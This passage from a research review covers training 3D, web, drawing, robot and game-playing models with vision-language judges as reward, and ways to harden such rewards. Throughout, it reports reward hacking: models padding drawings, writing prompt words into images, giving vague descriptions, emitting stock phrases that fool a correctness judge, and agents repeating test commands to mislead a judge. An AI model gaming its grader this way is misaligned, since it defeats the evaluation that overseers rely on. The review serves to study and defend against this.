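A program calculates which small changes to the object would raise the judge's score and applies them, alongside guidance from an image generator. When the judge was not asked about geometry, the method produced a cat with several faces. The same fault appeared when the judge saw only one view.

On a set of 110 prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting objects above those of every rival method, with an overall Elo rating of 1,269 against 1,203 for the next best. Bai and colleagues report no human study. Human checks would be especially useful because a method that traces the judge's answer back to individual pixels can find changes that raise the probability of "yes" without improving the object.

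People did confirm a large improvement in Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeVerse*. Their system helps a language model write a program that builds a 3D object. It works in this order:

1. A planner lists the object's parts, their sizes and how they attach.
2. Coding agents write the program, using tools that measure the result.
3. The system runs the program, repairs it if it fails, and checks the object for gaps, collisions and wrong dimensions.
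4. A VLM grades rendered views against a rubric and lists defects.
5. If the settings allow more rounds, an agent fixes the reported problems and the checks run again.

Measurements take priority over the VLM's judgments. A measured fault limits the score, and the system ignores VLM reports of floating parts if the check for connected parts finds nothing wrong.

The researchers compared objects that four models made with this system and with their usual coding tools:

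| Model | Judge's score with usual tools | Judge's score with 3DCodeVerse | People preferred 3DCodeVerse | Judge preferred 3DCodeVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.3 | 86.6 | 87% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4 | 87.7 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.4 | 85.9 | 89% | 84% |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the new objects about as often as people did. But these results provide little evidence about learning from visual verdicts, because the comparison on objects allowed no refinement rounds after the first version. The gain came mostly from planning, measuring tools, repairs and extra computation. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cost per object rose from about $0.04 to $3.31.

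Separate tests did allow refinement, and the average score for objects with moving parts rose from 0.605 for the first version to 0.789 for the selected one. The system selects versions mainly by the judge's score, so part of that rise could come from picking versions that the judge happened to score too high. Measurements can also account for much of the improvement. In one recorded run, the score for a three-legged stool rose from 0.410 to 0.933 over two rounds. Eight of the nine corrections the system issued after the first version came from measured errors, such as parts floating up to 21 centimetres away from the rest.

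Gao and colleagues also trained the weights of two open models, without using visual verdicts. They fine-tuned the models on existing programs, then ran preference training on pairs ranked by whether the program ran, how closely its shape matched a reference, or whether the output ended properly. After fine-tuning, 84.9% of a 9-billion-parameter model's programs ran on one benchmark, up from 0%.

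### Web pages judged from screenshots

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to write code for web pages, using scores from a visual judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A browser loaded each page and took three screenshots about a second apart so that the judge could detect movement. The judge scored the page against the request and suggested improvements, and the model being trained could then revise its code.

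If any required screenshot was invalid, the reward was zero. The judge also read the code, so without this rule it might have rewarded a page whose code looked convincing but that never loaded. Instructions to write code that a browser could run helped raise the share of pages that rendered properly from about 40% to 80% during training.

In an early version of the reward, Li and colleagues penalised the model when a revision scored lower than the previous attempt, and the model learned to revise less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it beats the best score so far, with up to ten tries. This prevents recorded scores from falling, but it can accept a revision because of a lucky score.

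A different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, evaluated the pages. Two other benchmarks used programmed tests and no model's opinion. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Version | Visual score (out of 100) | Web page tests passed | Long-project tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.59 | 65.00% | 3.00% |
| Trained on visual scores only | 24.89 | 63.25% | 3.48% |
| ReLook, no judge after training | 25.44 | 67.50% | 4.20% |
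| ReLook, with the judge's advice | 27.88 | – | – |

Training only on visual scores made Qwen's pages look better, but the model passed slightly fewer of the web page tests. The same training improved both appearance and test results for Llama-3.1-8B. The full method improved the test results of both models, which is good evidence that they learned more than how to get high scores from a judge. Qwen kept about 60% of its gain in visual score when the judge was no longer available.

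In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, five people ran the pages. By majority vote, ReLook's page was better on 50 tasks, equal on 30 and worse on 20. The version tested seems to have still received the judge's advice, so the result reflects both the training of the model's weights and the refinement. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues write that they conducted no additional human studies, which is hard to reconcile with this comparison. Training lasted at most 40 steps, too few to show whether the gain would last over the thousands of steps that Hong and colleagues used.

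### Code for drawings and mechanical parts

Models that write code for mechanical parts often don't need a visual judge. *IterCAD* (2026) describes training in this field as rewarding programs that run, have accurate geometry and fit the design's purpose. In *Ortho2CAD* (2026), a model reads technical drawings and writes a program for the part, and a computer compares the resulting solid with the correct one:

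reward = volume that both solids share / volume that at least one of them fills

The reward is 1 for a perfect copy. A model can't raise the reward by making the part look attractive, but the method needs a correct solid for every training example.

Models that produce vector drawings, which consist of code for lines and shapes, have been trained with different rewards. *RefineSVG* (2026) trains a model to copy an image, with a reward computed from visual similarity and code length. A drawing that fails to render loses its visual reward, as in ReLook, and also receives the harshest penalty. *VectorGym* (2026) also trains on feedback from rendered drawings, and separately uses a VLM judge, checked against human judgments, for evaluation. *VFIG* (2026) has a VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, compare each drawing with the original image and give four scores, and uses their average as the reward.

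When the specification is only text, there is no correct drawing to compare with. For this case, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RULER*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write six criteria for each prompt, covering content, visual quality and style. A VLM then scored each drawing on all six, and their weighted average became the reward for training Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared this with other rewards, using GPT-5 mini to grade the final drawings with one general rubric:

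| Reward | Aesthetic score, icons | Grade, illustrations | Grade, icons | Length of code, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.42 | 0.432 | 0.395 | 300 tokens |
| CLIP similarity, aesthetic score and HPS | 6.21 | 0.464 | 0.262 | 6,300 tokens |
| One rubric for all prompts | 4.79 | 0.660 | 0.591 | 300 tokens |
| A rubric for each prompt (RULER) | 4.87 | 0.693 | 0.683 | 700 tokens |

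The combined similarity and preference scores led to clear reward hacking. The model covered icons with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration, which raised the aesthetic score while the drawings got worse.

Models also exploited rubrics. When Ran and colleagues trained a model with a stricter set of criteria that left out style, it began writing words from the prompt into its drawings, even though one of the six criteria penalised this. The grade for illustrations fell to 0.536, lower than when they removed any one of the three groups of criteria from the original rubric.

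People compared RULER's drawings with those of five other systems on 150 prompts, without knowing which system had made each drawing. RULER won 122 comparisons with the original Qwen3-8B, lost 14 and tied 14. This is strong evidence that training on visual verdicts improved the drawings. But people didn't compare drawings from models trained with different rewards, so the evidence that writing a separate rubric for each prompt helps comes from GPT-5 mini's grades.

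Those grades could also exaggerate RULER's lead over systems that had not trained on a similar rubric. VectorFusion, which optimises each drawing separately with an image generator, got 0.611 for illustrations and 0.510 for icons, well below RULER's 0.693 and 0.683. But people were almost evenly divided, preferring RULER's drawing 73 times and VectorFusion's 64 times.

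## Agents trained on a model's verdict of success

A model that judges agents has to work out from a recording whether a robot arm or a game character has carried out its instruction, such as putting a kettle on the stove. Researchers call this success detection. In a simulator, a program can read the kettle's position, but a real kitchen has no such data and commercial games rarely expose theirs. Without a model as judge, engineers have to write a separate check for each task or pay people to watch every attempt.

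### Asking whether an attempt succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues turned success detection into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They called this format SuccessVQA and tried it on a simulated household, a robot arm that inserts gears, and first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. For each setting, they fine-tuned Flamingo, an early VLM with 3 billion parameters, on recordings in which human raters had marked when each task was complete. A program cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, and the correct answer was yes if the task was complete at the end of the clip.

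To judge a whole attempt, they combined the answers for its clips. With the gears, the first clip had to show failure and the last one success. In the household, a yes for any clip was enough, because success there could be a particular action rather than a lasting state. The household rule makes a false positive more likely as the number of clips grows. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of clips, a failed attempt with ten clips has about a 40% chance of passing, assuming the mistakes are independent.

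When the tests used unfamiliar instructions or changed what the camera saw, Flamingo did better than detectors built specifically for the household and the robot. The videos of people remained harder to judge.

By July 2026, robots could use a general model, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, to judge from a continuous video feed when to move on to the next step. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model found the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy, and that its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. It was much less accurate at judging partial progress. When it sorted video frames into five levels of completion, it chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing if the levels are equally common.

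These are Google's own tests, and they concern supervising a robot, not training one.

### How well accuracy predicts learning

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as judges of real robots. Each model received a recording and the robot's instruction, then rated the final state from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). The test has 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot, and a person checked the reference rating for each recording.

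Most collections of robot recordings contain mainly successes, which can't teach a judge to recognise failure. Lee and colleagues turned some of these successes into failures without filming anything new. For some, they changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot was paired with an instruction to put it on a shelf. For others, they kept the instruction and cut the video short. They then trained two judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 examples that also included real failures. Leaving out the manufactured failures raised the smaller judge's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

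The table shows how far, on average, some of the judges' ratings were from the correct ones. RoboArena is the largest of the 23 collections in the test, and its original scores come from people evaluating robots.

| Judge | Average error, all collections | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
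| Qwen3-VL 8B (RoboReward's starting model) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The middle column probably makes GPT-5 mini look better than it is. GPT-5 mini helped plan the altered instructions and filtered out examples whose ratings it judged wrong, and the people who made the final check could read its explanations. The column may also favor RoboReward, which was trained on labels from the same process. On RoboArena, RoboReward improved less with training, from 0.847 to 0.768, and GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboArena has more than a third of the recordings but hardly affects the middle column, because that column weights every collection equally.

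Accuracy also varied widely between collections. GPT-5's average error was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another, so a developer can't use the overall figure to predict how accurate a judge will be with a particular robot and camera.

To test whether a judge's accuracy affects learning, Lee and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on three tasks, using an off-the-shelf VLM and versions of it from different stages of fine-tuning as judges. The judges' accuracy correlated with the agents' eventual success at 0.83, which is good evidence that a more accurate judge usually makes a better reward. But the judges were all versions of one model, and the correlation may be weaker among judges that make different kinds of mistakes. Average error counts a failure rated 5 and a success rated 1 as equally bad, although they may affect training very differently.

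In the same simulation, agents learned nearly as well from a judge's estimates of progress as from true rewards, but clearly worse from a judge trained only to pass or fail each attempt.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not seen, using different sources of reward. They measured success over 20 attempts:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
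|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot clearly learned from RoboReward's rewards. It is less certain how far RoboReward falls short of a human judge, because 50% and 75% are 10 and 15 successes out of 20, and chance could produce that difference. The two models rank in the same order here as on the benchmark, but two models and two tasks provide only weak support for using the benchmark to predict how well a robot will learn.

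Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a predecessor of ER 2, made mistakes a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

When Lee and colleagues asked for a description of the failed drawer attempt, the model described fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box. Their request didn't mention the instruction, so the model can't have invented the success to match it. The model may have filled in what usually happens in videos of robots reaching for handles.

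### False positives in three games

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang and colleagues had already found that agents could learn less with a VLM's rewards than without them. However, they used an older method, in which a version of CLIP, fine-tuned for each game, measured the similarity between the agent's recent frames and an instruction. The agent received that score as an extra reward, rather than a reward based on a model's answer to a question about the attempt.

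The agents played Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses dangerous rooms to collect keys and treasure. In a third game, built in Minigrid, they had to visit objects in a given order. Huang and colleagues compared the similarity rewards with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which uses no instructions at all. The scores combine an agent's success rates on the steps of each game, and higher is better:

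| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Novelty and similarity, latest frame | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty and similarity, recent changes | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The similarity rewards hurt performance in Minigrid and Crafter. Adding them to the novelty reward cut the Minigrid score from 55.5 to 30.9 or less. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge were small.

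Huang and colleagues traced the problem to attempts that resembled the instruction without fulfilling it. They played recordings backwards, paired two-step instructions with recordings of only the first step, swapped the order of the steps, or put "do not" in front of the instruction. The similarity scores stayed high even though the recordings no longer matched the instructions. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

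Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal the problem in advance. In Crafter, the score's precision was 98% on test recordings, but those came from expert players, and a learning agent does many things that an expert never would. The Crafter result may also be due to the agents' fixed list of instructions, which didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that following the list held the agents back.

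These tests can't show how often a current prompted judge would pass a reversed or unfinished attempt. Such a judge can compare frames and reason about their order, which is hard to do with a single similarity score. But Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described the drawer as moving, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used no VLM, so the result doesn't depend on the type of judge. They read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge and gave rewards with deliberate errors. With only a reward for exploring, all agents reached the exit. Correct rewards for following the instructions made them learn slightly faster. When agents also earned small rewards for merely coming near each target, 73.3% reached the exit. When they could earn the rewards in any order, 16.7% did. Many kept walking towards the final door without the key that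 opens it.

The agents that received no instruction rewards in effect had a judge that never reported success. They did much better than agents whose judge sometimes reported success wrongly. A false reward gives an agent a reason to stop exploring.

Huang and colleagues also make this argument mathematically. They treat the extra reward as an estimate h(s) of how much the agent can still earn from situation s. Let V(s) be the most it could really earn, and W(s) the most it could earn once the estimates are part of its reward. The loss caused by a bad estimate is then at most a constant times A + B:

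A = expected sum of V(s) − h(s) along the best possible route

B = expected sum of h(s) − W(s) along the agent's own route

Both sums give less weight to later situations. False negatives make h too low, which raises A, but the agent can't raise A further because the best route is fixed. False positives make h too high, which can raise B, and the agent may then change its route to pass through more of the overrated situations. If h is low enough everywhere, B can't be positive. The argument compares upper limits on the loss, so it doesn't prove that every false positive causes a larger loss than every false negative.

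### A judge whose reward rises without success

Prompted judges can fail in the same way. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a task in which it has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, Qwen3-VL-8B judged the attempt visually and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the judge's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

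The judge's error rates make this less surprising. In successful demonstrations, it passed 5.3% of clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg and 0.6% of those in which it was. Its true positive rate was lower than its false positive rate, and according to the theory of Rad and colleagues, even random errors at those rates would push an agent away from success. Gumbsch and colleagues also asked for a verdict after every step, which gave the arm many chances to collect a false reward. In their other experiments, they asked only once, at the end of each attempt.

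Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's weights alone and improves its instruction before the agent starts learning:

1. An expert demonstrates the task a few times, and each moment receives a label for whether the task is complete. The simulated tasks used three demonstrations.
2. A program cuts each demonstration off after every step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones.
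3. A second VLM sees a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, the judge's error rates and five clips that it got wrong. It then writes a new instruction.
4. The judge tries the new instruction on all the clips, and the program keeps it if the result improves.
5. The search runs for 100 rounds. Gumbsch and colleagues repeat it ten times with two different models as the writer, and use the best instruction found.

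The program rates an instruction by

score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

so avoiding false positives counts for almost everything. An instruction that makes the judge fail every clip scores 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely escapes. This is why Gumbsch and colleagues run several searches.

In PickPlace-Can, the arm has to move a can into the right container. The original instruction described the bins and the task. The new one requires the can to sit stably in a compartment, with the gripper clear of it and no longer moving. The table shows how the judge's answers changed on this and three other tasks:

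| Task | Finished clips passed, before | After | Unfinished clips passed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |

With the new instruction for PickPlace-Can, the judge missed nearly a third of the real successes, yet the agent learned to complete the task more often. The agent also improved on NutAssembly-Square, where the judge now missed 93% of successes. These gains were measured using the simulator's own data, not the judge's verdicts.

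The agents probably did better with the new instructions because the original judge's false positives were systematic. That judge often passed attempts as soon as the arm had picked up the object, and an agent can easily learn to pick up the object every time. If the errors had been random, learning would have depended on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. That difference fell from 0.74 to 0.69 on PickPlace-Can and from 0.32 to 0.07 on NutAssembly-Square, so the new instructions should have slowed learning.

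The zero error rates in the last column are weaker evidence than the improvement in learning, because Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same clips they had used to choose the instructions. All the unfinished clips also came from demonstrations that went on to succeed, so none of them showed a typical failure of an agent in training, such as a dropped can.

Some of the instructions also describe things that aren't there. One refers to a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper changes how the stick looks to the judge. Another, for closing a box, requires the closed box to be off the table, though the task doesn't. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such wording can work because it matches how the model perceives the scene. But it also makes the judge depend on one camera and one setting, and they warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change. When they repeated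 the search on two tasks, the new instructions differed, but the agents reached similar success rates.

In further tests on two tasks, agents learned worse when the judge saw the whole video instead of five frames, received a demonstration alongside the attempt, or had to describe its reasoning. Replacing the judge with a model four times as large brought no substantial gain.

#### Conflicting results for RoboReward

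On four tasks in the simulator MetaWorld, Demo2Reward raised the agents' success rates by up to 40% over the same judge given the original instruction. It also beat every other VLM reward that Gumbsch and colleagues tried, including RoboReward, which didn't produce a useful agent on any of the tasks. They suspected that rescaling RoboReward's ratings had caused the failure, but on two tasks the original ratings and a simple pass-or-fail version did no better.

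This seems to contradict the real-robot results of Lee and colleagues, but the two tests differ in important ways. RoboReward learned mostly from recordings of real robots, and Gumbsch and colleagues think its training may not transfer to simulated ones. For their own simulated experiments, Lee and colleagues trained a separate judge on recordings from the simulator. The two groups also used different learning algorithms. Demo2Reward also had the advantage of three demonstrations of each task, while RoboReward had none.

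The results are compatible if RoboReward works on robots and cameras like those in its training data and poorly elsewhere. Agents trained with the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B, from which RoboReward was built, did complete some of the MetaWorld tasks. Specialised training may therefore have made the model a worse judge outside its specialty, as happened with one version of the 3D judge Gen3DEval.

#### A lid on a real pot

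Gumbsch and colleagues also tested Demo2Reward on a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot. A person demonstrated the task 20 times by remote control, and the search for a better instruction used ten of them. After about 100 practice attempts, the arm's success rate, averaged over three training runs, was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written reward based on the arm's position.

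For this task, success meant that the end of the arm came within a few centimetres of a target position. That is a reasonable proxy when the arm is holding the lid, but it doesn't confirm that the lid covered the pot. The experiment still shows that a prompted judge can guide a real robot to the right place without a programmed reward, and that the wording of the prompt can make a large difference.

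### Gemini as both teacher and judge

In these robot experiments, people chose the tasks. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used one model both to set tasks and to judge the results. SIMA 2 is an agent built on Gemini that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of human players and from tasks that programs could check. The team then put the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on, and let it practise without further human demonstrations.

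One Gemini model proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the current situation. SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a recording of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent had completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

The team also ran the process on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, so that they could tell improvement apart from changes in the choice of tasks. The original agent succeeded on less than a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

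But the same kind of judge supplied both the rewards and these scores. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings. The main results include no human ratings of the agent's attempts after training had changed its behavior. A score above the human average could mean that the agent had become more direct than people or had learned what Gemini rewards.

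A test of progress in the game gives firmer evidence. The agent that practiced on tasks chosen by Gemini got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2 when people gave it instructions step by step. The trained agent built a shelter within an hour. The game checks whether a player has the materials for a shelter, so a lenient judge can't explain the shelter.

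The team also trained SIMA 2 in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds from text or images. The agent's scores then also rose on most tasks in unfamiliar natural landscapes, which suggests that it learned skills that carry over. Gemini again supplied the scores, so part of this gain could come from errors that Gemini makes in both settings.

Using the judge's scores to choose practice tasks creates a further risk. The model that sets tasks can concentrate on skills with low scores, so if the judge wrongly gives high scores for crafting, for example, crafting will seem to need no more practice. The false positive then affects both what the agent learns from its attempts and which tasks it attempts.

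### Learning what the judge accepts

*VAGEN* (2025) rewarded agents for completing tasks and also used a judge to reward their descriptions of the scene, on the idea that an agent that understands what it sees will act better. During training, the descriptions became more generic. A judge can find little wrong with a sentence vague enough to fit almost any scene, so an agent can earn the reward without attending to the scene in front of it.

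Evidence from other kinds of task suggests that training can teach a model to do what its grader wants more generally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied OpenAI's language model o3 at several points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) models mathematically how traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, and seeking reward is one such strategy. Neither result comes from agents trained on a VLM's verdicts about recordings, so applying them to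 an agent like SIMA 2, which practises many tasks under one judge, is an extrapolation.

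## Ways to make the training signal harder to exploit

Some safeguards change the reward so that fewer bad items receive it. Others leave the reward unchanged and limit how far training can optimize for it, or measure the result another way. The example kitchens show how much each can help. Of 10,000 kitchens from the starting model, 100 meet the specification. The judge passes 90 of these and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so its precision is about 15%.

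### State checks alongside the judge

Suppose a program also checks the stored scene data for missing objects, wrong counts and collisions, and a kitchen earns the reward only if it passes both the program and the judge. If the program keeps all 90 good kitchens and removes 80% of the false passes, 99 remain, and precision rises to 90/189, or about 48%.

This assumes that the program catches the judge's mistakes as easily as it catches other bad kitchens. A program that catches 80% of all bad kitchens may mostly catch ones that the judge already fails. The gain then shrinks:

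| Share of the judge's false passes that the program catches | False passes left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99 | 48% |
| 50% | 248 | 27% |
| 20% | 396 | 19% |
| 0% | 495 | 15% |

A developer should therefore test the program on items that the judge wrongly passed, rather than on bad items in general. The program also lowers precision when it rejects good items. If it removes 80% of the false passes but rejects half of the good kitchens, precision is 31%.

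A state check can't determine whether a kitchen looks rustic, so Ye and colleagues also used a VLM. *SceneRig* (2026), which rebuilds scenes from single images, similarly uses rules to check structure and contact between objects, but relies on visual judges alone for appearance and lighting. Adding state checks therefore doesn't correct a judge's errors about how a scene looks.

Checks can also be too shallow. *SimWorlds* (2026) describes scenes that pass simple structural rules because their files are well organised, even though a chair leg floats above the floor or one object cuts through another. It adds two geometric rules: surfaces listed as touching must meet, and objects may not overlap unless the file specifies it.

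*iARCS* (2026) uses a language model to reduce the work of writing a check for every specification. Given a request for a TV stand that lets a farsighted person watch from bed, the model writes code that measures viewing distance and direction, and the result becomes the reward. This removes the visual judge's errors, but if the model chooses the wrong distance, training will optimize for it.

It also matters how the check and the judge are combined. *ScenePilot* (Zhang, Wang and Zhou, 2026) repairs scenes one edit at a time and undoes any edit that doesn't raise a weighted sum of physical, spatial and VLM scores by a set margin. A large enough rise in the VLM's score can therefore outweigh a new collision. Requiring edits to pass both the check and the judge prevents this. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses checks that can only subtract reward. Its agents could mislead a judge by rerunning the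 same test command several times, which looked like repeated attempts to fix a problem, so a program now penalises such repetition.

Ning, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VibeWorlding*, trained agents that build and edit 3D worlds with a combined reward. A program first looks for collisions and floating objects. Only a world that passes goes to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which judges whether it is coherent and fits the request. About a quarter of the requests have a known correct result, so a program can score them without a judge. The table compares the automatic score with the share of results that art annotators accepted without knowing which model had made them:

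| Agent | Automatic score | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, original | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| After learning from examples | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 59.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 57.3% | 33.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the automatic score by 24.8 points and the share of results that people accepted by 27.2 points, so people confirmed the improvement. Based on the percentages, each model probably had only about 30 results, so the exact gain is uncertain. People were stricter than the automatic judge, but the gap was even larger for GPT-5.5, which had not trained against this judge, so reward hacking is not needed to explain the gap.

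Ning and colleagues report no run without the physical checks, so the checks' contribution can't be separated from the judge's. Even with the checks, the share of physically sound worlds produced by a smaller agent stayed near 60% throughout reinforcement learning. Withholding the reward from worlds with collisions stops training from favouring them, but an agent may still not learn how to avoid collisions.

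The smaller agent's reward rose smoothly on requests with known results, from 0.14 to 0.64, and less steadily on judged requests, from 0.04 to 0.37. Ning and colleagues attribute the difference to the reliability of the reward. It may also come from the scoring, since only requests with known results earn partial credit.

### Stricter thresholds and abstention

A stricter judge passes fewer bad scenes but also rejects more good ones. Suppose 1% of kitchens are good, and a higher threshold lowers the pass rate from 90% to 60% for good kitchens and from 5% to 1% for bad ones. Precision rises from 15% to 38%. In a group of eight kitchens, the chance of at least one false pass falls from 33% to 8%, while the chance of at least one true pass falls only from 7% to 5%. Gumbsch and colleagues made the same tradeoff in their prompt search.

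Rejecting good kitchens slows learning. The harm is greater if the rejected kitchens are all of one kind, because the generator then learns to avoid that kind. A threshold also can't filter out mistakes the judge makes with confidence. If the judge gives a black painting the same confidence score for "laptop" as it gives a real laptop, no threshold will separate them.

*SeekJudge* (2026) compares three judges used to train agents that operate desktop software. A rule-based check also scored every attempt but did not affect training in these runs. Each judge's pass rate rose over 75 steps, but the rule-based check did not confirm 25.0 points of the rise for CUAJudge, 4.2 for SeekJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis. OS-Themis was strict, with an initial pass rate 16.9 points below that of the rule-based check.

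The three judges differ in more than strictness, so this comparison is only suggestive. A small unconfirmed rise in pass rate also doesn't mean the agents learned the most. OS-Themis's pass rate rose by 7.9 points, of which about 5 were a real gain.

A judge can be allowed to abstain when it is unsure, so that a person can decide instead. One way to detect uncertainty is to accept a verdict only if several judges agree. In Kohli's test of nine text judges, all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, which left more than two thirds undecided. The unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote on all items. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous.

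The developer must also decide how training treats items on which the judge abstains. If they get zero reward, abstention works like a stricter threshold. If training skips them, it does not discourage the generator from making items that confuse the judge.

### Panels of judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how shared mistakes limit a panel whose judges give numerical scores. Let c be the error that all J judges make on an item and u the error peculiar to each judge. If these are independent,

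variance of the panel's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement between judges = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal the shared error, however many judges there are. If every judge overrates shiny kitchens by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if shiny kitchens really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a state check.

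When a developer picks the best of K items by the panel's average score, the expected overestimate of the chosen item's quality is at most

√(2v × ln K)

plus any error that is the same for every item with that specification. If the errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the panel's error. For illustration, nine judges with equally large errors, correlated as strongly as those of Kohli's judges, would lower this limit by about 32% compared with one judge, at nine times the cost. No number of such judges could lower it by more than 38%.

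*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows the same weakness with a panel as the reward. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. The reward was the log probability that a judge, at first the model itself, would answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model wrote phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

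Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The model being trained found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted. It was also one of the judges, so a fully separate panel might have lasted longer.

Showing the judge the true answer on a small share of the problems worked much better. When this share was 10%, accuracy stayed stable, and at 1% it fell only slightly. For scenes, the closest equivalent would be to mix in tasks whose results can be fully checked against stored data, such as moving an object to a given position. Ning and colleagues used such a mixture but didn't test whether it prevents reward hacking on the judged tasks.

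### Separate judges for training and evaluation

A second judge not used in training helps the developer notice when the reward has stopped measuring quality, though it doesn't make the reward more accurate. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a large Qwen model only for evaluation. One of the paper's measures takes only the outputs that the training reward scored above the earlier model's outputs for the same inputs, and counts how many the evaluation judge classes as hacking. This shows whether the training reward gives high scores to the wrong outputs, which an average over all outputs could hide.

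The extra cost is small if the second judge scores only a sample. The main weakness of this method is that both judges may pass the same bad items. A rule-based check, as in SeekJudge, is a better comparison where one exists. The second judge also becomes less independent if the developer keeps using its scores to choose prompts, settings or versions of the generator, because those choices then favour whatever that judge gets wrong.

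Treating a second judge's answers as the truth also distorts estimates of a panel's errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes by the reference judge look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Researchers can tell the two apart by using two references whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact check and a judge from outside the panel.

### Limiting and stopping training

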